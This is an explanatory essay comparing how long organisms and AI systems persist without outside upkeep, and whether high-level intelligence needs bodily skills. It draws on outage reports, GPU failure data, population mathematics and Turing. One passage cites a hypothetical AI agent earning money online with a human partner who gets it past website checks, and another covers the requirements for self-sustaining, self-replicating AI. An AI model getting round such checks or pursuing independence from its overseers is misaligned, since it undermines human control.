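# Tenacity in Organisms and Machines, and Whether High-Level Intelligence Needs Low-Level Environmental Skills

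## What do the two claims say?

Writers who compare living things with artificial intelligence (AI) often make two claims together. The tenacity claim is that evolution has made organisms far better than artificial systems at persisting in the open world. The prerequisite claim is that general intelligence requires basic skills such as moving, perceiving and navigating.

Without help, a brown rat finds food, heals from cuts and can breed within a few months of birth. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can prove theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove, but it stops when its data centre loses power. According to OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora*, a power failure at a cloud provider disabled databases at 10:40 in the morning on 26 December 2024, and ChatGPT did not fully recover until 6:20 in the evening. OpenAI had copies of its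 databases elsewhere in the world, but switching a whole region over to them took manual work by the cloud provider, and the last services came back only when the provider had restored the affected region.

SpaceX's data centre in Memphis had a similar failure in September 2026. Yang (杨), in the Chinese news report *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, traces it to construction work that accidentally disturbed a power line. Some of the company's Grok models went offline, and the failure also affected Anthropic and Google, which rent computing power from SpaceX. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude failed the same morning, though Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

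An outage like this does not destroy a language model, because the model is a file of numbers. These numbers are the billions of adjustable weights in a neural network, which is a very large formula. Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the true next token got probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, so a token rated at 50% adds a penalty of about 0.7 and one rated at 1% adds about 4.6. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards developers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as code. Many models now learn from images as well. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroAI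 and Beyond*, a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, that such a model has only two time scales, a long, expensive training period and a fast period of use. The weights stay fixed during use, whereas a rat keeps learning until it dies.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps. Usually, a language model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model picks its next step.

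### What has to last, and who does the repairs

Tenacity is the capacity of a system or its descendants to go on existing and functioning in an uncontrolled environment. The definition requires functioning in order to exclude things like granite, which last but do nothing. It includes descendants because a single rat is not tenacious by itself. Few wild rats reach a third year, but a population of rats in a port can last for centuries, and the lineage, meaning the unbroken line of parents behind any one rat, goes back more than three billion years. The lifespan of a rat and the age of its lineage therefore differ by a factor of about a billion.

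The answer also depends on upkeep, which means energy, repair and replacement parts that come from outside, usually from people. A wild rat's food doesn't count as upkeep, because the rat gets it for itself, but laboratory rats and human babies do get upkeep. Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, makes a similar distinction: organisms harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas current AI systems only pursue goals that someone else assigns. It would be unfair to compare a wild rat with a staffed data centre, or a caged rat with an abandoned one, because in each case only one of the two gets upkeep.

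| What lasts | Rats without upkeep | Language models without upkeep | Language models with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A year or two | A running copy stops when the backup power does | Years on one set of machines, while technicians swap parts |
| Population | Decades or centuries, while food and shelter hold out | All running copies stop; the files survive until the disks decay | As long as someone pays to run or copy them |
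| Lineage | Over three billion years of descent | None so far: no model has produced a successor without people supplying chips and power | One version after another, as developers train them |

The tenacity claim is most plausible for populations and lineages that receive no upkeep. It is much less clear when they do, since a file that people keep copying has no natural lifespan. Robustness, which means keeping a function going despite damage or changed conditions, is only one part of tenacity. OpenAI had spare databases, which are a form of robustness, but it still had to wait for outside engineers.

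### What counts as a skill, and what counts as intelligence

Low-level environmental skills are perceiving, moving, handling objects, navigating and avoiding harm in a physical environment. "Low-level" here means roughly that the skills are standard across a species, not that they are easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that machines did better at adult reasoning tasks than at the perception and movement of a one-year-old. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) give the examples of a pigeon that flies home across more than 100 kilometres and a leopard that times its pounce. They say nobody calls an individual pigeon clever for flying home, or a person clever for learning to walk, because evolution has given these skills to nearly every member of the species. They attribute any intelligence in such skills to the species.

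High-level intelligence is abstract reasoning, planning, language and science, across many domains. The prerequisite claim can be tested only if the definition of high-level intelligence leaves out physical skill. Fellous and colleagues offer a broad definition of intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex, changing environment. This makes the prerequisite claim more or less true by definition, because an animal that cannot perceive, move or avoid harm will not survive for long. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. Although this definition looks neutral, anything without a body fails it too if carrying a tray of glasses counts as a domain.

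Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a researcher in developmental robotics, would object to this exercise. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he denies that intelligence comes on a single scale or that human intelligence is general. Ants, for example, solve problems of living in extreme climates that people are very bad at solving. He thinks whether a creature needs a body depends on the problems it faces in its surroundings, so he declines to give a general answer. That seems right, but it leaves open the narrower question of whether one particular set of abilities (reasoning, planning, language, science) can exist without another particular set.

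### Three readings of "necessary"

The strict reading is that a system without low-level skills cannot have high-level intelligence. Fellous and colleagues come close to this view, hypothesising that embodiment (having a body through which a system senses and acts on its surroundings) is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The body may be simulated. Their main reason is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and they add that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with that of humans. Pothos and Widdows attribute symphonies and complex scientific theories to language combined with embodiment, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that knowledge and skills are learned by exploring and handling the world rather than by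 taking in data passively.

The strict reading would be false if even one system clearly reasoned, planned and did science across many fields without being able to perceive, move or navigate. The known examples of general intelligence, which Bakshi calls a sample of one, are weak evidence that no such system can exist. Every agreed case has a body, but every one also eats and descends from fish, so a trait they all share may not be necessary for intelligence.

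A defender of the strict reading could reply to any counterexample that it isn't really intelligent. Fellous and colleagues allow this reply when they suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be key to the "actual" kind. Unless someone can name a task that the actual kind performs and the simulated kind fails, no observation could count against the strict reading.

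Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue against the strict reading in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence as four properties and ask whether each one requires a body.

- **Motivation** needs some way of ranking states as better or worse. Symbols alone cannot supply the ranking, so it has to come from grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they are about.
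- **Prediction** needs neither a body nor grounding. Language models predict text very well from its statistics.
- **Understanding of causes** needs interaction: the agent acts, sees what changes, and learns which changes were its own doing. The surroundings must have consistent rules, but they can be digital.
- **Learning from experience** needs a way to value states and a way to move towards better ones. Programs have done this in chess and Go, to a superhuman standard.

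None of the four items on the list needs a body, so intelligence does not need one either. The argument is valid but depends heavily on the list, and Ma and Narayanan say that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. It will not persuade someone who thinks physical intuition belongs on the list.

Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, holds that a disembodied thinker without senses could in principle have conscious thought, though of a limited kind. If he is right, the strict reading is not logically necessary, but it could still be true of every machine that anyone can build.

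Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, discusses Zoe, a character invented by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. Zoe is almost a thinker without senses, but Chalmers does not count her as a pure case, partly because she had sensory experiences in the past. Her case leads to the next reading, since a mind may keep what it once learned through a body.

The inherited reading requires that either the system or those it learned from had the low-level skills. A language model has never touched a cup, but it has learned from people who have, and their text may convey some of what they learned by seeing and handling things. Oudeyer's account of meaning suggests how, since he says that many words describe relations between what a body can do and the effects it produces. A system would refute the inherited reading if it reached high-level intelligence with no low-level skills of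 its own and no human text, images or demonstrations to learn from. The closest example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself, but Go is only one game. "Learned from" must also be limited to teaching or data. If it covered everyone who helped to build the machine, the inherited reading could never be refuted, because all engineers have low-level skills.

On the practical reading, which is the last and weakest, learning low-level skills first is the easiest or most reliable route to high-level intelligence. A single system that succeeds without a body does not refute this reading, because it might have taken a harder route. A refutation would have to show that a route that skips the low-level skills is faster, takes fewer resources or fails less often. Ma and Narayanan reject the strict reading but accept something like this one. They concede that AI will probably arise first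 from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build.

### Turing's two routes

Alan Turing weighed both routes before any machine existed that could test them. He first did so in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report that remained unpublished in his lifetime, as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes. One way to build a thinking machine, he wrote, would be to take a whole man and replace him part by part with television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, which would seriously endanger ordinary citizens, and even then it would have no experience of food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way, but much too slow and impracticable.

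Turing proposed starting instead with a brain more or less without a body, which could work on games such as chess and poker, learning and translating languages, cryptography, and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive because it is the most human of these activities, but he feared that it depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible. Turing therefore accepted only half of the practical reading, since he thought the route through the body was more reliable but not easier.

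Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered how much work it would take to program a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that the machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage, which would take sixty programmers fifty years to fill at his own pace of a thousand digits a day. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better ones. Turing compared this to natural selection, except that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the mutation. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but this did not worry Turing much, because Helen Keller, deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that education works so long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

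On the closing page, Turing returned to the choice of where to begin. He wrote that many people would start with something very abstract, like chess, while others would give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. In 1948 he had listed language, with a warning, among the tasks for a brain without a body, but here he paired it with sense organs. He does not seem to have considered that a machine might learn English by reading a large part of everything written in it.

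### Why the two claims are independent

The two claims are independent. Each could be true or false whether or not the other is true. Turing, for example, could ask how to make a machine think without asking how long the machine would last. The claims are easy to confuse because avoiding harm is both a low-level skill and a way to stay alive.

The first claim is that organisms outlast machines, and the second is that machines fall short of general intelligence until they learn to see and move. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots with something like the second claim in mind.

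The tenacity claim could be true even if the prerequisite claim is false. In that case, a machine that has never perceived or handled anything could do first-rate science, but the building that houses it would stop working within weeks if the staff left. The agent that Ma and Narayanan imagine fits this case. It earns money online by selling code and data processing, with a human partner who gets it past website checks, and they assume in a footnote that computation and energy are abundant. Their argument about intelligence takes unlimited upkeep for granted, but this doesn't weaken it. Tenacity can also exist without high-level intelligence. Hossaini argues that evolution produced robust agency in bacteria, slime moulds and insects long before cognition.

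The tenacity claim could instead be false while the prerequisite claim is true. For example, solar-powered machines might copy themselves across a desert and outlast the rats, but the only ones ever to do mathematics might be those that first learned to walk and pick things up.

Finally, both claims could be false. A mind that has only ever dealt in symbols could run for a hundred thousand years because simple repair robots keep replacing its parts. The robots have low-level skills, but the mind has none and has learned nothing from the robots. This case suggests that a system probably needs low-level skills to last without outside upkeep, though the part that thinks need not have them.

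Inferring one claim from the other requires a further premise, such as that only a system that has to keep itself alive can have its own goals. Some theorists hold that premise, but it needs separate evidence.

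## Why do living things persist so well?

Organisms are made of less reliable parts than machines are. Cells age, mutate and die, and many proteins last only hours or days, while a silicon chip can keep its structure for decades. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, see this unreliability as one reason why organisms adapt so well. A body that must constantly rebuild itself already has much of what it needs to cope with injury. Engineers, by contrast, usually rely on error correction to stop faults in one layer from reaching the next.

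Pezzulo and Levin name five design principles of living things, though they say the list is neither complete nor uniform. Organisms act on their own behalf from the start. They assemble themselves from parts that are themselves active, and they never stop rebuilding. They exploit physical constraints, as when an animal lets gravity swing its legs. Signals run between all the parts, so the whole organism can steer them towards a goal. Pezzulo and Levin are mainly interested in intelligence, but these principles also help to explain how bodies last.

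According to *Origin of cancer*, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano attributed the robustness of living systems to redundancy, modularity and feedback. Redundancy means having spare parts. Modularity keeps damage local, as when a tree drops a diseased leaf. Feedback measures errors and corrects them. For example, when blood sugar rises after a meal, the pancreas releases more insulin, which brings it back down.

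### Repair and spare parts

Hydra, a small freshwater polyp, is an extreme case of self-repair. It replaces all its cells within four weeks and can regrow after losing most of its body. *Forever young* (2015), from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, reports that researchers kept about 1,800 of these polyps over almost ten years and found that their risk of death stayed at 0.6% a year, regardless of age. In adult humans the risk rises with age and can reach 50% a year among the very old. If the polyps' risk never rises, about 5% of a group (0.994^500) will still be alive after 500 years.

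This is an extrapolation, because nobody has watched a Hydra for 500 years. Staff also placed food in each polyp's tentacles three times a week, held the temperature at 18 °C and kept predators out. The experiment is good evidence that self-repair can stop a body from wearing out, but it gives little indication of how long a polyp would last in a pond.

The same arithmetic works for a machine. If it fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it is still running after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). For example, if a machine's mean time between failures is 1,000 hours, its probability of running for a year (8,760 hours) without repair is e^(−8.76), or about 1 in 6,400. The constant rate is a simplification, because new machines often fail from manufacturing defects and old ones from wear.

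Spare machines alone help little. If machines fail independently, an owner would need about 4,400 of them for a 50% chance that at least one is still running at the end of the year.

Repair makes a much bigger difference. Suppose there are only two machines, one is enough for the job, and mending a broken one takes ten hours on average. The first breakdown comes after about 500 hours. About 100 times out of 101, the repair finishes before the other machine fails. The pair therefore survives about a hundred breakdowns, or nearly six years on average, before both machines are out of action together. Without repair, the average is 1,500 hours, or about nine weeks.

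Bodies also combine spare capacity with tissue growth. A person who donates a kidney can live normally because the other one grows and takes over much of the lost filtering. Skin and gut have no large spares, but they continually replace their cells.

### Different parts for the same job

Identical spares often fail for the same reason. Bad fuel stops both engines of a twin-engine boat, whereas a boat with sails and oars can still move when the wind drops. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* uses these boats to explain degeneracy, which in biology means that parts with different structures can do the same job.

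Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, adds that such parts do the same job under some conditions and different jobs under others. For instance, cells can process glucose by two chemical routes, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway. Either can replace the other, although their overall effects differ. In yeast, the proteins of one family normally have separate roles during development, but they can do each other's jobs when the cell makes them in different amounts.

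Nerve circuits are another example. The pyloric rhythm, which drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, comes from a small network of neurons. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two computer models of this network that have quite different ion channels and synapses but fire in the same pattern. Recordings from real animals confirmed that the rhythm stays the same despite structural differences between individuals.

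Overlapping abilities also let spare capacity in one place relieve a shortage in another. Suppose that Ann can do jobs 1 and 2, Ben jobs 2 and 3, and Cat jobs 3 and 4. Ann has time to spare on job 1 when job 4 suddenly needs more workers. Cat moves to job 4, Ben takes over job 3 and Ann takes over job 2. If each of them could do only one job, Ann's spare time couldn't help with job 4. Whitacre thinks that chains like this make degenerate systems more robust than you would expect from counting their spare parts.

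In simulations described by Whitacre, systems with redundant proteins withstood mutations well but could produce few new forms. Systems with degenerate proteins were more robust and better at producing new forms, even though both kinds of system had the same total of protein functions. The models were abstract, and Whitacre presents his wider account as a hypothesis. Biologists have found degeneracy in many places, but nobody knows how much it contributes to the robustness of real organisms.

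Engineers have a good reason to avoid this kind of overlap. Whitacre, following the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, notes that planners prefer to give each part one job because that makes cause and effect easier to trace. This helps when a technician has to repair a machine, but an organism has no technician, so it loses nothing if its parts are hard to understand.

### Energy, and agency before thought

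Repair takes energy and materials, which organisms have to find for themselves. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, explains why this matters by comparing bacteria with viruses. Both carry genetic information, but a virus outside a cell is inert, whereas a bacterium takes in energy and uses it to maintain and copy itself. Hossaini concludes that information alone cannot hold a physical system together. Isolated DNA decays, and a language model's file of weights is also inert on its own.

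He starts from this to argue that agency came before intelligence. He defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. An organism dies if it fails to find energy and rebuild itself, so survival is its first goal.

Hossaini also gives examples of simple systems that solve difficult problems. Bees, and digital systems modelled on them, scan targets with particular flight movements, which lets them do numerical tasks without a concept of number. A slime mould tackled a hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. In 1998, researchers reported that a crude robot with a simple neural network had learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini says its limited vision, movement and memory helped. He concludes that a machine able to produce its own replacements could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive shellfish, without being intelligent.

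Bacteria are his best evidence because they persisted for billions of years before brains existed, so tenacity cannot depend on having a brain. The other examples are weaker, because solving a problem in a laboratory is not the same as surviving outside one. The robot that could avoid a wall had no ability to build another robot.

### Control at many levels

Cells, tissues and organs each keep their own conditions within bounds, and chemical, electrical and mechanical signals coordinate them. Pezzulo and Levin describe experiments in which a salamander's tail, grafted onto its flank, slowly turns into a limb. Cells at the tip of the tail become fingers even though they are uninjured. No single cell represents the shape of a finger, and the signals that reshape the tail come from the body as a whole.

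Bodies can also reach the same result by different means. A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells. When experimenters produce newts with extra copies of the genome, the cells are larger, and fewer of them form a tubule of the usual size. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around to form the tube.

In two other experiments, animals faced problems that their ancestors had probably never met. Researchers gave tadpoles eyes on their tails, with optic nerves that ran to the spinal cord instead of the brain, and the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. When researchers exposed planarian flatworms to barium, the worms lost their heads but then grew new ones that worked in barium. The worms had changed the activity of only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes.

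These results are impressive because organisms cannot have evolved a specific response to barium or to an eye on the tail. But newts and flatworms are unusually good at regenerating. A human cannot regrow a head, or any more of a finger than the tip. Control at many levels also doesn't remove every weak point, since a person whose heart stops will die within minutes unless someone intervenes.

Active parts can also endanger the organism. In cancer, cells disconnect from the body's signals and go back to surviving, migrating and multiplying for themselves. Pezzulo and Levin note that robots don't get cancer, because their parts have very little autonomy. They expect this could change if engineers build machines from more independent parts.

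### Why populations are hard to wipe out

Repair cannot save every individual, so tenacity over long periods depends on reproduction. Suppose that each individual gives birth at rate *b* and dies at rate *d*. Let *q* be the probability that all the descendants of one founder eventually die out, along with the founder. The founder dies before giving birth with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), and the line ends. Otherwise there is a birth, and two lines must now die out, which has probability *q*². This gives

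*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*).

The equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. Extinction is certain if births do not outpace deaths, and otherwise its probability is *d*/*b*. With *n* founders, all *n* lines have to die out, so the probability is (*d*/*b*)^*n*, the formula in *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics*.

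If the birth rate is 10% above the death rate, a single founder's line has a 91% chance of eventually dying out. That chance falls to 39% with ten founders and to about one in 14,000 with a hundred. By comparison, the lone machine had about a one in 6,400 chance of lasting a single year.

For dividing cells, *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* states the assumptions that the rates are constant and that one cell's fate does not affect another's. Neither is quite true of a wild population, because food runs short as numbers grow. The Verhulst model, which *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) describes, accounts for this by making each individual's risk of death rise with the size of the population. Growth levels off at the carrying capacity, and a long enough run of bad luck eventually drives the population extinct, though this usually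 takes an enormously long time. *Bet-hedging against demographic fluctuations* (2017) notes that the extinction rate is exponentially small in the carrying capacity, so doubling the capacity roughly squares the expected time to extinction.

The assumption of independent deaths matters more. A drought or an epidemic can strike every individual at once. *Invasion rate versus diversity in population dynamics with catastrophes* (2020) accounts for this by multiplying the probability of survival by the probability that no catastrophe occurs. If a disaster that kills everyone has a 1% chance of happening each year, a population of any size has at most a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving a century.

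Large numbers still help when shocks kill only some of the population, but much less than the simple formula suggests. The biologist Russell Lande studied populations that suffer shared shocks and grow up to a fixed ceiling, called the carrying capacity. *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth* (2017) reports his finding that the expected time to extinction increases only as a power of the carrying capacity, provided that long-run growth is positive. Doubling the carrying capacity then multiplies the expected time by a fixed factor instead of squaring it. The American chestnut had billions of trees when a fungus from Asia arrived around 1900. Within about fifty years the fungus had killed nearly all the mature trees, though many roots survive and still send up shoots.

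Living in several places helps a species persist. Suppose that a species occupies two islands, that each has the same independent 1% chance of a disaster each year, and that animals from one island resettle the other before the next year begins. The species dies out only if disasters strike both islands in the same year, so its risk of extinction over a century is about 1%, compared with 63% on a single island. Migration plays the same role here as repair does for the pair of machines.

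Variation also protects populations. In many bacterial populations a few cells lie dormant, and an antibiotic that kills growing cells may leave these alive. Mutations can also make a cell resistant to the drug. If one cell in a million is resistant, a population of 100 million contains about a hundred resistant cells. By the formula above, extinction is then very unlikely if those cells divide 10% faster than they die. Their offspring inherit the resistance, so the next dose does less harm. Copies of a language model lack this protection because they share the same weights and therefore the same flaws.

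### The eye and the camera

A camera is a better instrument than an eye for taking pictures, since it can have a higher resolution, zoom in on distant objects and distort light less, but it can't maintain itself. A scratch on its lens stays there, dirt stays until someone wipes it off, and the camera stops working when its battery is flat. An eye grows in an embryo, without a factory, and it heals small scratches, washes itself with tears and gets its energy from the blood.

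The argument for evolved designs is that they cover more functions than engineered ones. An engineer works from a list of requirements, while natural selection acts on anything about an eye that affects whether the animal survives and breeds, including things no engineer would have thought to list.

Comparing the eye with a camera makes a fair point, but it overstates how well the eye maintains itself. Human eyes develop cataracts, and a damaged retina does not grow back. The eye also relies on the rest of the body for its upkeep, much as a camera relies on its owner. A camera with access to a repair shop and a battery factory can stay in use for a very long time, but the eye has the advantage of always being attached to the body that repairs it.

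Natural selection also adapts organisms only to the conditions that past generations met. An eye has no protection against a laser pointer, and a camera on a spacecraft works in a vacuum that would kill a person within minutes.

### Narrow limits and extinct species

Many organisms are delicate outside their usual conditions. A person can die when body temperature rises about five degrees above normal. Reef corals often bleach, losing the algae that feed them, when the water stays just one degree above its usual summer maximum for a few weeks. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can survive being dried out for years by shutting down their metabolism almost completely, but in that state they last without functioning, as a model's file does on a disk.

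Some of this fragility may be a result of robustness. According to the theory of highly optimised tolerance, which Whitacre discusses, complex systems become robust to the disturbances they meet often but can become very fragile to rare ones. A modern airliner with electronic controls copes with gusts and broken components far better than the Wright brothers' first aeroplane did. But a total loss of electrical power could bring down the airliner, while the Wrights' controls did not use electricity. Mammals are a little like the airliner in that they hold their temperature steady through summer and winter but need a large and regular supply of food to do it.

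The fossil record is a more serious problem for the tenacity claim. By common estimates, more than 99% of species that ever lived are extinct, and a typical mammal species lasts only a million years or so. Ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, lived in the seas for over 300 million years and survived several mass extinctions. They died out around 66 million years ago, at about the time an asteroid impact killed off the non-avian dinosaurs. Hossaini calls life "effectively immortal" given the right inputs of energy, which is plausible for life as a whole, since it has never died out, but false for nearly every species.

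Looking only at survivors can also mislead us about how well living things persist. A rat's lineage is very old, but the last member of a species about to die out has a lineage just as old. The mathematics in *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics* can be used to calculate how strong this effect can be. Suppose a thousand lines start with one founder each, and births exactly balance deaths, so that no line has any advantage. After 999 average lifetimes, each line has a one in a thousand chance of still existing, so about one will be left. But a line that does survive has a thousand members on average. A visitor who found this large, ancient family might well ask what made it so successful, although it survived by luck. The same bias affects how we see old machines, since the clocks in a museum are the ones that nobody threw away.

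Luck can't fully explain why living things persist, because we can observe their survival mechanisms in experiments. A flatworm regrows its head in a laboratory, for example, whether or not its ancestors survived by luck. When survivors pass on the traits that saved them, natural selection also makes their descendants' survival less dependent on luck. A lineage's long survival is then evidence that it will continue, but only while it faces the same kinds of danger. Ammonites, for example, survived several mass extinctions before dying out 66 million years ago.

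## How long do machines and software last without human upkeep?

Machines have no offspring to replace them, so a broken machine stays broken until someone repairs it. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) compiles failure records for unmanned ground vehicles, the small robots that soldiers and rescue teams steer from a distance. The records cover 15 models and come from 10 studies, including one of the search for survivors at the World Trade Center in 2001. On average, the robots ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. If failures come at a constant rate, a robot that averages 20 hours between failures has a 30% chance of getting through a full day without one, and a robot that averages 6 hours has a 2% chance. Thirteen of the robots were in regular use for two years, and they were out of order more than half the time.

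Robots have improved since then, though the makers of humanoid robots mostly publish demonstrations, which are hard to compare with failure records. In October 2026 Figure AI announced that its Figure 03 robot had walked on a treadmill for nine days in a row. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026), it took 1.2 million steps and covered about 560 kilometres. The company wanted to run the robot until it broke, to find faults that short demonstrations miss. If the robot had no failures in those 216 hours, its mean time between failures is probably at least 72 hours, since a robot with a lower mean would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting that long. That would be several times longer than for the robots of 2005. But the robot didn't have to handle mud or stairs, it got its power through a cable, and a company is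 more likely to announce a good run than a bad one.

A shop is a little closer to the open world. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that six robots from the Chinese company Agibot worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store on 2 and 3 November 2026, and that two did not perform well enough to be kept on.

Factory robots last far longer than field robots. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, notes that manufacturers claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or about 5 to 11 years of continuous running. He is sceptical about how well whole production cells do in practice, but the gap between factory and field robots is too large for exaggeration to explain most of it. A factory arm stands on a dry, level floor, repeats the same movements and doesn't have to find its own power. The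 factory keeps its surroundings constant, so it doesn't have to cope with unfamiliar conditions as a rat does.

The best evidence that machines can last without hands-on repair comes from space. NASA's rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 for a mission of 90 Martian days and kept working until June 2018, when a dust storm blocked sunlight from its solar panels. Wind had sometimes cleaned the panels. The space probe Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and was still sending data in 2025. Both machines lasted many years longer than any wild rat lives, but engineers on Earth planned their work and sent them new software. In 2024, engineers moved some of Voyager's code to get around a failed memory chip. The tenacity claim is therefore sometimes false for individuals. But Opportunity could not reproduce, so it left nothing to replace it when it stopped.

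### Thousands of chips in step

AI computing uses so many chips that failures are frequent, even though each chip is fairly reliable. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually detailed figures for the training of a large language model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Over 54 days, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours. The GPUs ran for a combined 21 million hours in that time, so there was one interruption for every 51,000 hours of a GPU's running time, which is nearly six years. Faults in the GPUs themselves caused 59% of the interruptions. Counting only those, each GPU would cause an interruption about once in ten years.

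Each chip handles part of the calculation, and none can start the next step until all have finished. If one chip fails, the whole job may therefore have to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights.

Newer data from Meta show more reliable chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs in a server, that is one interruption per chip about every nine and a half years. At 100,000 GPUs, however, the paper reports one failure every 18 minutes. The smaller job's rate would give one every 50 minutes, so interruptions per server seem to rise with the size of the cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) quotes another estimate for 100,000 GPUs of one failure every 30 minutes.

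Each restart at that size took up to 10 minutes, which left only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training. Salpekar and colleagues' remedy resembles the modularity of living things. They divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs. Each group trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the groups regularly combine what they have learned. When a chip fails, only its group stops. That group then copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins the rest. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

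Some clusters are less reliable than these. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which works out to one failure per GPU every 11 months. It also cites a finding that GPU servers fail orders of magnitude more often than ordinary cloud servers.

Software handled nearly all of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. The software detects a fault, takes the server out of the job and restarts the job on working machines, but the server stays faulty until a technician replaces the part. A person who breaks their right hand can similarly switch to writing with the left, but the broken hand will also heal.

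*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are shares of the machines, and failed machines are never repaired or replaced, a cluster would lose half its machines in between 13 months and just under three years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that power and cooling never fail and that old machines break no more often than new ones.

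Some faults are also hard for software to detect. A chip can produce wrong numbers without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, this and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which Meta's engineers traced to only seven servers. Each time, people needed between several hours and several days to find the cause. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped above ten million. The engineers now run the same calculation repeatedly on suspect servers and look for results that differ.

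### What a data centre needs from outside

A data centre depends on a long chain of supplies, and some of them run out much sooner than others.

| If this stops | Roughly how long AI computing could continue |
|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes, before the chips slow down and then shut off |
| Electricity from the grid | A day or two at many sites: batteries for some minutes, then generators until the fuel runs out |
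| Spare parts and technicians | Months to a few years with fewer and fewer machines, if no pump, switch or power unit that everything relies on breaks first |
| Chip factories | Until stocks of spare chips run out, then a few years more |

The surroundings affect a data centre even when nothing is broken. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips ran more slowly in the midday heat. When tens of thousands of GPUs paused or restarted together, the site's power use fell or jumped by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid.

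Chip factories are the hardest item on the list for a machine to supply for itself. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each has about 100,000 parts, which come from a large network of suppliers. The factories also need extremely pure water and chemicals, and workers who know how to keep the process running. A system making its own chips would therefore have to reproduce much of an industrial economy.

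Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, tried to list every technology that AI would need to sustain itself in the physical world. The list has 21 entries, including self-repair, spare parts, semiconductor factories, energy, mining and sensing. He then considered four cases: human help on site, human help from a distance, no human help on Earth, and no human help in space. Opportunity and Voyager belong to the second case. He concluded that full independence could take more than a century at the current level of technology, and that human help could greatly shorten this.

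Yamakawa's list of technologies is more useful than his forecast. He asked language models to rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). Those ratings reflect what people had written about the technologies by 2024, and AI has advanced quickly since then. But even an AI that could design a chip factory quickly would still need people or machines to build it.

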